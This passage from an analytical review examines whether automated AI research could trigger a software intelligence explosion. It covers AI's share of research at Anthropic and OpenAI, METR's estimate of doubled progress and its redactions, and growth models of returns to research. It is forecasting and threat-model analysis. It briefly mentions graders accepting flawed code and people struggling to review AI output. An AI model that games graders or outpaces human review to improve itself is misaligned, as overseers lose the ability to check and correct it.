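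The paradox is also a weaker obstacle to an intelligence explosion than to automating all work, because much of AI research consists of reading, reasoning and programming, which machines do well. Machines may also be getting better at the tasks they have done badly. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil now expects AI to be able, by next year, to beat any video game on the online store Steam and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

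### Reed's argument about missing data

Even an excellent learning method needs something to learn from. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts for the sake of argument that AI research becomes fully automated, but denies that general superintelligence would soon follow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Reed thinks an AI improving itself inside a data centre would keep improving at tests but perform disappointingly in the outside world.

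Reed observes that models become good at what they practise. Mechanize, Erdil and Besiroglu's company, builds practice environments for AI. Reed reports that, by the company's own account, one engineer spends a week on each environment to fix one observed failure. He argues that if skills learned through reinforcement learning spread widely from task to task, companies would not need to buy such environments one at a time, and would have shown better evidence of transfer by now.

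For most work, there is no material for an AI to practise on. Programming is the exception, because the internet contains actual programs. It has only commentary and advice on tasks such as raising money from investors or negotiating with an armed group. Reed compares learning from such material to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He says Claude can write persuasively about the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. He thinks methods that learn from fewer examples would not help where there are no relevant examples.

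Reed doesn't think simulation can fill the gap either. Researchers who don't understand a job can't tell whether their simulated version rewards the right things. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of repairing software. Markets are even harder to simulate. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, Reed argues that what customers want becomes known only through what they do when someone offers them a product. AI would therefore have to gather that information by working in the economy, at the economy's speed.

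The mathematical results that followed Reed's May essay are consistent with his view, since proofs, like programs, consist of text. His inference from the companies' behaviour is weaker, because a company may buy practice environments as the quickest way to a better product this year, even if broader methods are possible. People can also do well in a firm about which no training data existed, by learning after they arrive. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person would still have to enter the economy, as Reed says, but it might need weeks of experience in a job instead of millions of recorded attempts.

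Suppose current methods need a million scored attempts to learn a job, and automated research cuts that to a thousand. A job with 5,000 recorded attempts would become learnable, but for a job with none, the AI would still have to make a thousand attempts at real work. A large company could supply a thousand customer-service calls in a day. A new product takes a year to succeed or fail, so even a company that ran a hundred launches at once would need ten years to supply a thousand.

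Reed argues that automated researchers trying to invent such an efficient learner would need a varied set of real problems to tell good learning methods from bad ones. Patel's unfamiliar video games partly meet this need, since each is a new problem with its own score, and developers could add unfamiliar programming languages and branches of science. It is unknown whether a method that learns games and programming languages quickly would learn a business as quickly. KataGo's weakness against rings of stones shows that a system can do well on the problems it usually encounters but fail on slightly different ones.

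## How much AI research do AI systems do, and has it made progress faster?

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does, which provide direct evidence on whether AI's skill extends to AI research. AI does a large and fast-growing share of the work. It is harder to tell how much faster progress has become, because the parts of the work that AI hasn't sped up can hold back the rest.

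### What AI does at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released Claude Code, its coding agent, in February 2025. The typical engineer was also adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. Neither figure covers other parts of research, such as choosing experiments and interpreting their results.

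Chan and colleagues cite a later figure for research and development as a whole. In a September report, Anthropic said that AI completed 1% of this work by itself in March 2026 and 26% in August, with only high-level human supervision. This is a better guide to automation than the share of code, but it depends on how the company divides and weights the work. It also doesn't translate directly into speed. If AI did 26% of the work and people did the other 74% at their old pace, total output would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times what it was. Any larger gain would have to come from AI helping people with their part.

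Anthropic also ran narrower tests of how well Claude does different parts of the job.

| Task | Claude's result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended problems in everyday coding sessions | 76% success in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier | Another copy of Claude judged success |
| Speeding up code that trains a small model | About 52 times as fast, compared with 3 times a year earlier | Anthropic fixed the goal and the score in advance |
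| Finding ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one | Closed 97% of a performance gap, compared with 23% for two people | People chose the problem and how to score it |
| Choosing the next step in an investigation | Better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time | All 129 cases were ones in which the researcher had taken a detour |

A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the training code four times as fast, so Claude is far better than people at that task. The gap in the supervision experiment was the difference between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. The two people worked for about a week, while the agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The last test comes closest to measuring research judgement,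 but it compares Claude with researchers at moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so a model could win most of the comparisons and still have worse judgement than those researchers usually have.

In March Anthropic also asked 130 research staff how much they produced with its newest model compared with working without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which Anthropic thinks is somewhat too high. People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR experiment in early 2025, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, though they had less practice with AI than Anthropic's staff. METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

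### What AI does at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day that a human researcher worked. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) pointed out that this figure measures running time, not results. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to it as one that makes a discovery in that time.

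A follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, gave OpenAI's estimate that in October the agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, which runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day on agents. The median researcher used $2,400 worth at list prices.

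These tasks came from OpenAI's own research, which makes the figures more relevant than most benchmarks. But the success rate depends on which tasks researchers hand over. The 46% figure is too high for the job as a whole if researchers keep the hardest tasks for themselves, and the rise from 23% understates the improvement if they hand over harder tasks as the agents get better. The rate also leaves out the time people spend checking results and redoing failures, and the value of tasks an agent finishes with a little help.

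OpenAI warned in September that overall progress would probably speed up less than these measures indicate. People still set the company's research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue and whether to train a larger model.

### Erdil's objection about tidy tests

Erdil objected in 2025 that real research, unlike the tests AI did well on, involves huge codebases and vague instructions. The objection about codebases is now much weaker, since Claude writes most of the code in Anthropic's own codebase. AI also handles vaguer instructions than it did. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computers, and Claude tried one setting after another until it found that an obscure debugging option was causing the crashes. Claude did in about two hours what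 would normally take a person two or three days.

The instructions in that case were vague about the method, but the goal was clear because everyone could tell whether the jobs had stopped crashing. Anthropic says Claude is still far behind people at choosing goals, in both engineering and research. AI also sometimes fails when the goal is clear. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 could not solve some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced researchers had solved in hours or days.

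Anthropic argues that choosing goals may not hold AI research back much. New ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something bigger, finding out what breaks and fixing it. If Claude does that work, each person can direct much more of it. This argument is plausible for the next few years of ordinary progress. But Anthropic expects people to become a bottleneck if they can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. An intelligence explosion would need far more progress than one company's researchers could direct and review by hand.

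### From more code to faster progress

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, estimated what eight times as much code would mean for research. In the simplest version of the estimate, research requires both code and other work, such as thinking, and AI speeds up only the coding:

U = M^β

U is how many times as much research each person gets done, M is how many times as much code they produce, and β is the share of their time they spent coding before AI. If M is 8 and they spent half their time coding, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

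The result barely changes with the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is low, at 0.5, people would spend most of the time AI saves them on other work, so they would have to code about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. They would get 2.75 times as much research done. If the elasticity is high, at 3, they would spend nearly all their time coding, so coding 4.2 times as fast would be enough to produce the same amount of code. They would then get 3.07 times as much research done.

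The value of the code matters more. In METR's 2025 experiment, programmers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become 1.83 times as wordy, the real increase is about 4.4-fold and U falls to around 2. People may also be producing code that adds little to research and that they would not have written by hand. After allowing for such problems, Kwa gave a central estimate that coding agents had made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

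Progress doesn't speed up by the same factor, because research also needs compute for experiments. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

overall speedup = (researcher speedup)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

With the same compute, researchers who work 2.8 times as fast would make progress about 1.8 times as fast, and researchers who work twice as fast would make progress less than 1.5 times as fast. Code output could therefore be eight times as high while progress is much less than twice as fast.

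### METR's estimate of a doubling

The most detailed outside study of whether progress has sped up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It could not freely explore the company's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

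METR based its public estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The confidence interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later rise look steeper, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Overall, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a true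 figure of 1.3 or 3. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely performance on these reflects ability in the wider world.

METR then estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial speedup in late 2025, but guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%. If Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast.

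Readers can't check the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. Full access did not settle the question for METR, which says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

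Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, criticises Anthropic for giving the public less information than it had. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In a confidential version, it gave a central estimate just under 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models of mid-July had already crossed its early warning threshold.

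METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised the redactions. It also disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and capabilities. The public evidence for the estimate is weaker than the evidence METR says it saw, though none of this suggests that the estimate is wrong.

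### How much faster would researchers have to be?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must have become far more than twice as fast if AI has doubled overall progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the hidden evidence. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If each normally supplies half and compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows a range of two to three.
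2. Better software comes from researchers' work and from compute for experiments. If both matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of the researchers' speed, so they have to work four to nine times as fast.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. After several months of this, researchers need a further boost just to maintain the pace, which brings the figure to perhaps ten.

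A researcher who is ten times as fast does ten days of work in a day, including thinking and talking to colleagues. Such a researcher is worth more than ten ordinary ones, who would have to coordinate and would sometimes duplicate each other's work.

Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold gain from the company's internal models, close to her result. But other calculations of how much faster researchers must be for the same doubling give very different answers. Greenblatt's formula gives only about 3.5 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about five times, and quotes Anthropic as saying that a doubling would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed, which would be about 40 times if that gain was fourfold. This range is too wide to confirm that AI caused the acceleration.

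Kwa's figure of 2.5, based on code from the spring, is also below all of these. Researchers may have become much faster by October, since AI was doing a steeply rising share of the work by itself. Or something other than AI research assistance may have contributed more than METR thinks.

### A lasting acceleration or a late jump?

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had over the two years before. One possible cause is the reasoning training that OpenAI introduced in 2024. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump and also improved two to three times as fast as other models. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused the speed-up by doing research.

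In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observed that the 2024 acceleration came mainly from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores did not start improving faster until late 2025, when their pace increased by about the same factor. Each company had sped up only once, whereas one might expect progress at four times the original pace if agents were now doubling it on top of the gain from reasoning training. nostalgebraist therefore suggested that Anthropic might simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

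This would explain why METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other companies, and it fits METR's view that something other than AI assistance helped start the acceleration. However, Anthropic had released a reasoning model by February 2025, so the explanation holds only if Anthropic expanded this kind of training considerably later. METR's hidden evidence included data on reinforcement learning and may address this point, but outsiders cannot check.

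The release of a larger family of models, Mythos, could also have produced a jump. Anthropic's index rises by 29 points a year at the new rate, compared with about 15 before. A single jump of 14 points followed by a return to the old rate would produce the same total after a year, but it would be no evidence of faster growth in the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that one could argue for such a jump from public models alone, but he thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out because they continue along the steeper line.

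dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and proposed a mixture of the two. A substantial jump with Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fitted the data well. On that reading, Anthropic has sped up in a way that may last, but by less than a factor of two. The public scores come from too few models to separate these possibilities with much confidence.

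### Time horizons

METR's other main measure, the time horizon, doesn't depend on Anthropic's data. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The model itself may be much faster, so one with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in minutes. METR timed people on a range of mostly software tasks, tested models on the same tasks, and found the task length at which each model's success rate dropped to 50%. In March 2025 the best models' horizon was about 50 minutes and had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

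*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) estimates that models' time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached a horizon of 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The old trend would have taken the horizon from 50 minutes in March 2025 to only about six hours, though the comparison is rough because the tasks changed. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted them. Models were also improving at tasks that are hard to score.

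A drop in doubling time from seven months to 3.6 makes progress nearly twice as fast, which is close to the doubling that METR found at Anthropic. But part of this speedup began before AI did much research. Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration in the growth of time horizons to October 2024, which would have cut a seven-month doubling time to five months. Automated research might explain only the remaining drop, from five months to 3.6.

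Long horizons are also hard to measure. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated how long the rest would take them. It also found that the trend depended somewhat on its choice of tasks. And a model that succeeds only half the time on a 27-hour task is less useful if a researcher needs an afternoon to discover each failure.

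### Pretraining loss

Researchers can also look for acceleration by tracking how fast a company's pretraining loss falls from one base model to the next. This is a useful check on estimates based on benchmark scores, such as METR's for Anthropic.

Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the compute and data used in training, suggest that loss should fall more slowly over time. They predict that multiplying compute by a given factor removes a constant fraction of the avoidable loss. If each year's increase in compute removes 10%, an avoidable loss of 1.00 falls to 0.90, then 0.81, then about 0.73. The yearly improvement shrinks from 0.10 to 0.09 to about 0.08, even though compute keeps growing by the same factor. A loss that falls faster over time is therefore a large departure from the usual pattern.

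Pretraining loss can also be used to test nostalgebraist's explanation. Reasoning training happens after pretraining, so it can't directly lower a base model's loss, although reasoning models could help by writing better training text. If the loss starts falling faster, something in pretraining must have improved. But one company's loss record can't show that another company's acceleration had the same cause.

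A falling loss also doesn't show who or what was responsible. A much larger training run, a better network design or better data could each lower the loss, whether people or AI agents did the work. The loss also depends on which text the model is predicting, and code written by AI may be easier for a similar AI to predict than code written by people. If the loss falls twice as fast, models' abilities aren't necessarily improving twice as fast.

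### Naam's claim that nothing had sped up

In September 2026 Ramez Naam, a technologist and investor, claimed that no acceleration was visible. This conflicts with Epoch AI's evidence that progress since 2022 became faster from 2024. The claim was much easier to defend if limited to the effect of AI doing research, because the data on public models were consistent with a single jump at Mythos and Epoch had a good explanation for the 2024 change.

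Three sets of data have appeared since then:

- METR's assessment included unreleased Anthropic models, whose scores make a single jump less likely.
- The time horizons of public models were doubling about every 3.6 months by November, nearly twice as fast as the original trend.
- OpenAI's agents completed 46% of their two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. This is rapid improvement, but two figures can't show whether it was faster than before.

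METR's index scores and time horizons have largely different weaknesses, and together they make it hard to argue that nothing has sped up. They provide less support for METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. Naam's scepticism about that estimate remains reasonable because the best evidence is still not public.

### Why a doubling is not yet a loop

Even if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, the resulting improvements may not be speeding it up further. If a company's AI makes research twice as fast and never speeds it up more than that, the company makes two years of progress every year, or six in three years. If each year's improvements double the speed again, it makes the same two years of progress in the first year, but four in the second and eight in the third, for a total of fourteen.

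Even to hold the doubled pace steady, AI has to keep making researchers faster, because, as Cotra's third step implies, improvements get harder to find as research goes on. For progress to speed up further, AI's help has to grow faster than the work gets harder. Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to trigger an explosion, although newer systems are probably approaching it.

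The doubling also happened while compute was growing. According to Kwa, compute triples every year. A software intelligence explosion would have to continue without more chips. Forethought assumes that compute normally supplies half of all progress. If so, a doubled pace would drop to about 1.5 times the old one as soon as compute stopped growing. It would probably drop further, because researchers would have less compute for experiments than they had expected.

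METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Until it can, better models will speed up the next round of research only as far as people can find good uses for them. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, but Anthropic removed the details of its bottleneck analysis from the public report.

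## When would automated AI research keep speeding itself up?

Most numerical arguments for and against a software intelligence explosion start from some version of a simple model that economists use to relate a technology's progress to the effort put into it. In this model, whether progress would keep accelerating after full automation depends on a single number, r, the returns to research effort.

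### The growth model

Let S stand for the level of AI software, measured by how much work a company gets out of a fixed amount of compute. If S doubles, the same chips do twice as much. The model is:

growth rate of S = a · E^λ · S^(−β)

E is research effort, and a is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers makes software grow twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, software grows only 1.4 times as fast, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers make software grow half as fast once it is twice as good.

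While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies hire. Now suppose AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers, so E grows in proportion to S. Replacing E with k · S, where k is another constant, gives:

growth rate of S = a · k^λ · S^(λ−β)

Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Doublings get shorter if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1.

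After software doubles, further improvements are harder to find. Keeping up the old pace takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort, but the automated workforce has only doubled. The table shows what happens if β is 1 and the first doubling takes a month.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort needed to keep the pace after a doubling | 2.69 times | 2 times | 1.78 times |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 1.23 times | the same | 0.87 times |
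| Length of the tenth doubling | 6.5 months | 1 month | 9 days |
| Time for ten doublings, a 1,024-fold gain | 30 months | 10 months | 5.8 months |

At r = 0.7, software never stops improving, but each doubling takes almost a quarter longer than the last, and the burst of progress fades within a few years. At r = 1, progress continues at a steady rate. At r = 1.2, each doubling is shorter than the last, and all of them together take only 7.7 months, so the equation predicts infinitely good software within eight months. That can't happen, and r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Toby Ord, adds that such runaway growth also requires the time for each round of improvement to shrink rapidly towards zero.

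### Estimating r from past progress

When a technology improves at a steady rate, E^λ · S^(−β) stays constant, so r equals the number of times the technology doubled divided by the number of times research effort doubled. For example, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. That is just over four doublings of research effort. Density doubled about 20 times over roughly the same four decades, so r is about 5.

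Ideas about chips therefore became much harder to find even though r was far above 1. Chip progress didn't explode because chips weren't doing the research, so better chips didn't add researchers in proportion. The figure also isn't directly comparable with estimates for AI. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom's measure of effort is based on spending, which includes equipment as well as people, and that r is lower if only the labour increases.

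In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected estimates of how quickly AI software had become more efficient.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 16 months to train (2012–2019), 15 months to run (2012–2017) |
| Translation | 4 to 6 months |
| Go | 4 months |
| Dota | 25 days |
| Language models, training, 2012–2023 | 8 months (95% interval: 5 to 14) |
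| Language models, cost of running, since late 2021 | 3.6 months |

The figures for translation and games come from rougher analyses of short periods. Eth and Davidson relied mostly on language models. They thought the 8-month estimate was too slow because it leaves out post-training improvements, and the 3.6-month estimate too fast because it includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settled on about 6 months for both training and running models. At that rate, r would be below 1 only if research effort had doubled more than twice a year. They measured effort by the number of human researchers and concluded that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown.

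They also found that, outside AI, close to half the types of algorithm had hardly become more efficient in several decades, and only about a quarter had doubled in efficiency more than once a year on average. AI software has thus improved unusually fast, and its past rate of improvement would be a poor guide to future progress if that progress came to depend on a different kind of algorithm.

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which cover computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central values of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Only one interval lies entirely above 1, so the estimates favour acceleration but don't establish it. Ho and Whitfill think the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

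It is hard to count everyone who contributed to a field's progress. Ho and Whitfill counted the different people who had published papers in the field, which leaves out researchers elsewhere whose ideas it borrowed, such as a computer vision idea used to improve language models. If the omitted fields grew faster than the counted ones, true effort grew faster than the count and the estimate of r is too high, while if they grew more slowly, it is too low.

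A larger difficulty is that compute for experiments grew along with the number of researchers. Suppose, as an invented example, that each year software doubles twice, the number of researchers doubles once, and compute triples, which is about 1.58 doublings. Counting only researchers gives an r of 2, which implies an explosion. But if researchers and compute contribute equally, effort grows by the average of 1 and 1.58, or 1.29 doublings a year, and software doubles 1.55 times for each doubling of both inputs. In an explosion with fixed compute, only labour would grow. Labour supplies half the effect, so the relevant r is half of 1.55, or about 0.78, which implies a slowdown.

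Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this problem probably makes existing estimates too high. Some of the best improvements, such as the transformer, give large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in little runs, so people might credit software for progress that also needed more chips. Other omissions bias the estimates downward. Most estimates ignore improvements in post-training and tools, and they treat a better model as equivalent to more copies of the old one, although a brilliant researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could.

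The existing estimates of r are based on how much compute a company needs to train its models, but the size of an automated workforce depends on how much it needs to run them. Nobody knows whether research effort has similar returns in both.

### From r to a pace

Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's estimates for the three fields, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last (2^(−0.39)). They assumed the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how quickly software alone is cutting the compute needed for training. After nine doublings, which take about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

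The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but λ and β also determine how sharply. If λ were 0.5 and β were 0.36, r would still be 1.39, but each doubling would take 91% as long as the last. Reaching ten times today's pace would then take about 24 doublings and 44 months. This would still be a large acceleration, but software would have to become about 16 million times as efficient to reach that pace, instead of about 500 times.

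A λ of 1.40 is hard to accept for a very large workforce. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, the opposite of what happens when researchers duplicate each other's work. If full automation suddenly increased research effort 900-fold, as in a scenario Forethought uses, a λ of 1.40 would make software progress almost 14,000 times as fast, which nobody forecasts. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have tested such models on growth of a few per cent a year, and that the models may fail for extremely large amounts of labour. Their 17-month figure is therefore best read as an illustration of what acceleration could look like.

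Their calculation is also cautious because it starts at today's pace, although full automation would probably bring a jump in pace. By their estimate, OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens to do what takes a person a working day, so that output would match the daily work of about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. Even 2 million would be hundreds of times as many researchers as a leading company employs. These figures assume that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

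### How large an explosion would be before it faded

Davidson and Tom Houlden built the jump into their model for Forethought, which is the source of the probabilities of 60% for three years of progress in one and 20% for ten. They also gave software a ceiling. In their version of the growth model:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p measures how strongly extra AI labour speeds up progress while compute for experiments stays fixed. Both p and r are lower than they would be if compute grew along with labour. After each doubling, the model subtracts a constant amount from r, chosen so that r reaches zero when software can't get any better. Davidson and Houlden ran it many times with inputs drawn from these ranges:

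| Input | Range | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress from full automation | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| r when full automation arrives | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Room for software to improve | a million to ten million billion times | about ten billion times |

The first row assumes a 900-fold increase in labour, with each human researcher replaced by 30 AI systems that are equally capable and think 30 times as fast. In a survey, five AI researchers expected such a workforce to make overall progress 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average of about 5. When they estimated the gains from separate sources, such as fewer bugs and better small-scale experiments, the average rose to 14. Davidson and Houlden converted these answers into speed-ups of 10 and 28 times for software alone, so their central value of 8 is lower than either. The survey is weak evidence because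 it relies on five people's guesses about a workforce that nobody has seen.

An eightfold speed-up from 900 times as much labour implies a p of about 0.31. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently been doubling every three months, so the first doubling after automation takes about 11 days. With this p and the model's central values, later doublings shorten only slightly, to about 10 days by the seventh. By then r has fallen below 1, and doublings start to get longer. After a year, software has doubled about 22 times and a single doubling takes nearly two months.

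The loop hardly accelerates in this central case. The speed comes mostly from the initial jump, and the loop mainly keeps the pace from dropping too soon. With r at 0.7 and the same eightfold jump, software would still double about 12 times in the first year, three times as often as before automation. With r at 1.2 but only a twofold jump, it would double about eight times. The size of the initial jump therefore matters more in the first year than whether r is just above or just below 1, although the value of r matters more the longer the process lasts.

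The ceiling is the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden estimated that if the first fully automating system took 10²⁸ operations to train, training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. They added guesses about how far software could surpass human learning, for example with better data. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson's colleague James Tillman doubts one estimate of how far AI could exceed the brain's efficiency. That estimate extends a formula relating a model's performance to its size and the amount of data it learns from, and it implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. A formula fitted to existing models can easily be wrong that far outside the range of the data.

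A low ceiling on software improvement would limit the explosion whatever the value of r. If software could improve only a millionfold, it could double only about 20 times, fewer than the central case produces in a year. Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whose scepticism Davidson and Houlden cite, doubt that an explosion would continue beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms, which is just over three doublings and would look like an unusually good year for AI.

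If Davidson and Houlden are right, the result would be far larger. They cite Greenblatt's guess that a millionfold gain might allow a company to run 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable. On that guess, a company that started with 30,000 AI systems as good as top experts would end up with 30 million superhuman ones. Davidson and Houlden think progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as recent progress, and could be more than ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a radically new approach to AI. That is much slower than the explosion over days or weeks that some earlier writers thought possible.

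### The case that the loop is too weak

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the feedback from better AI to further AI progress is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology, but sees no evidence of a sudden jump to superintelligence. He also notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

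The strength of a loop depends on how much of an improvement comes back after one trip around it. Naam's calculation appears to use a model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economists Wu and colleagues (2026). The model multiplies the elasticities around each loop to find its strength, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. Suppose AI that is 10% better increases research output by 5%, and 5% more research output makes AI another 5% better. The loop's strength is then 0.5. The next round adds 2.5%, the one after that 1.25%, and the total approaches 20%. If the strength were 1 or more, the improvements would continue without any further push.

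If the threshold is 1, Naam's figure means that the loop's strength is between 0.1 and 0.2. AI's help would then make any improvement from people or new chips 11% to 25% larger, and the extra progress would stop when those improvements did. Wu and colleagues also roughly estimate that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but they add that it appears to be getting stronger.

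In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Smith (2026) summarises several arguments that Naam gives for his figure besides his claim that progress had not sped up. One is that OpenAI's data show AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process. Naam also argues that each gain in AI's ability should speed up research by less than the one before, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money.

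In November 2026, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas made a more technical case in *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* According to Smith, they accept that AI progress has accelerated but show that research spending has grown so much that each unit of progress costs more than the last. They also estimated an economic model of the feedback loop and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

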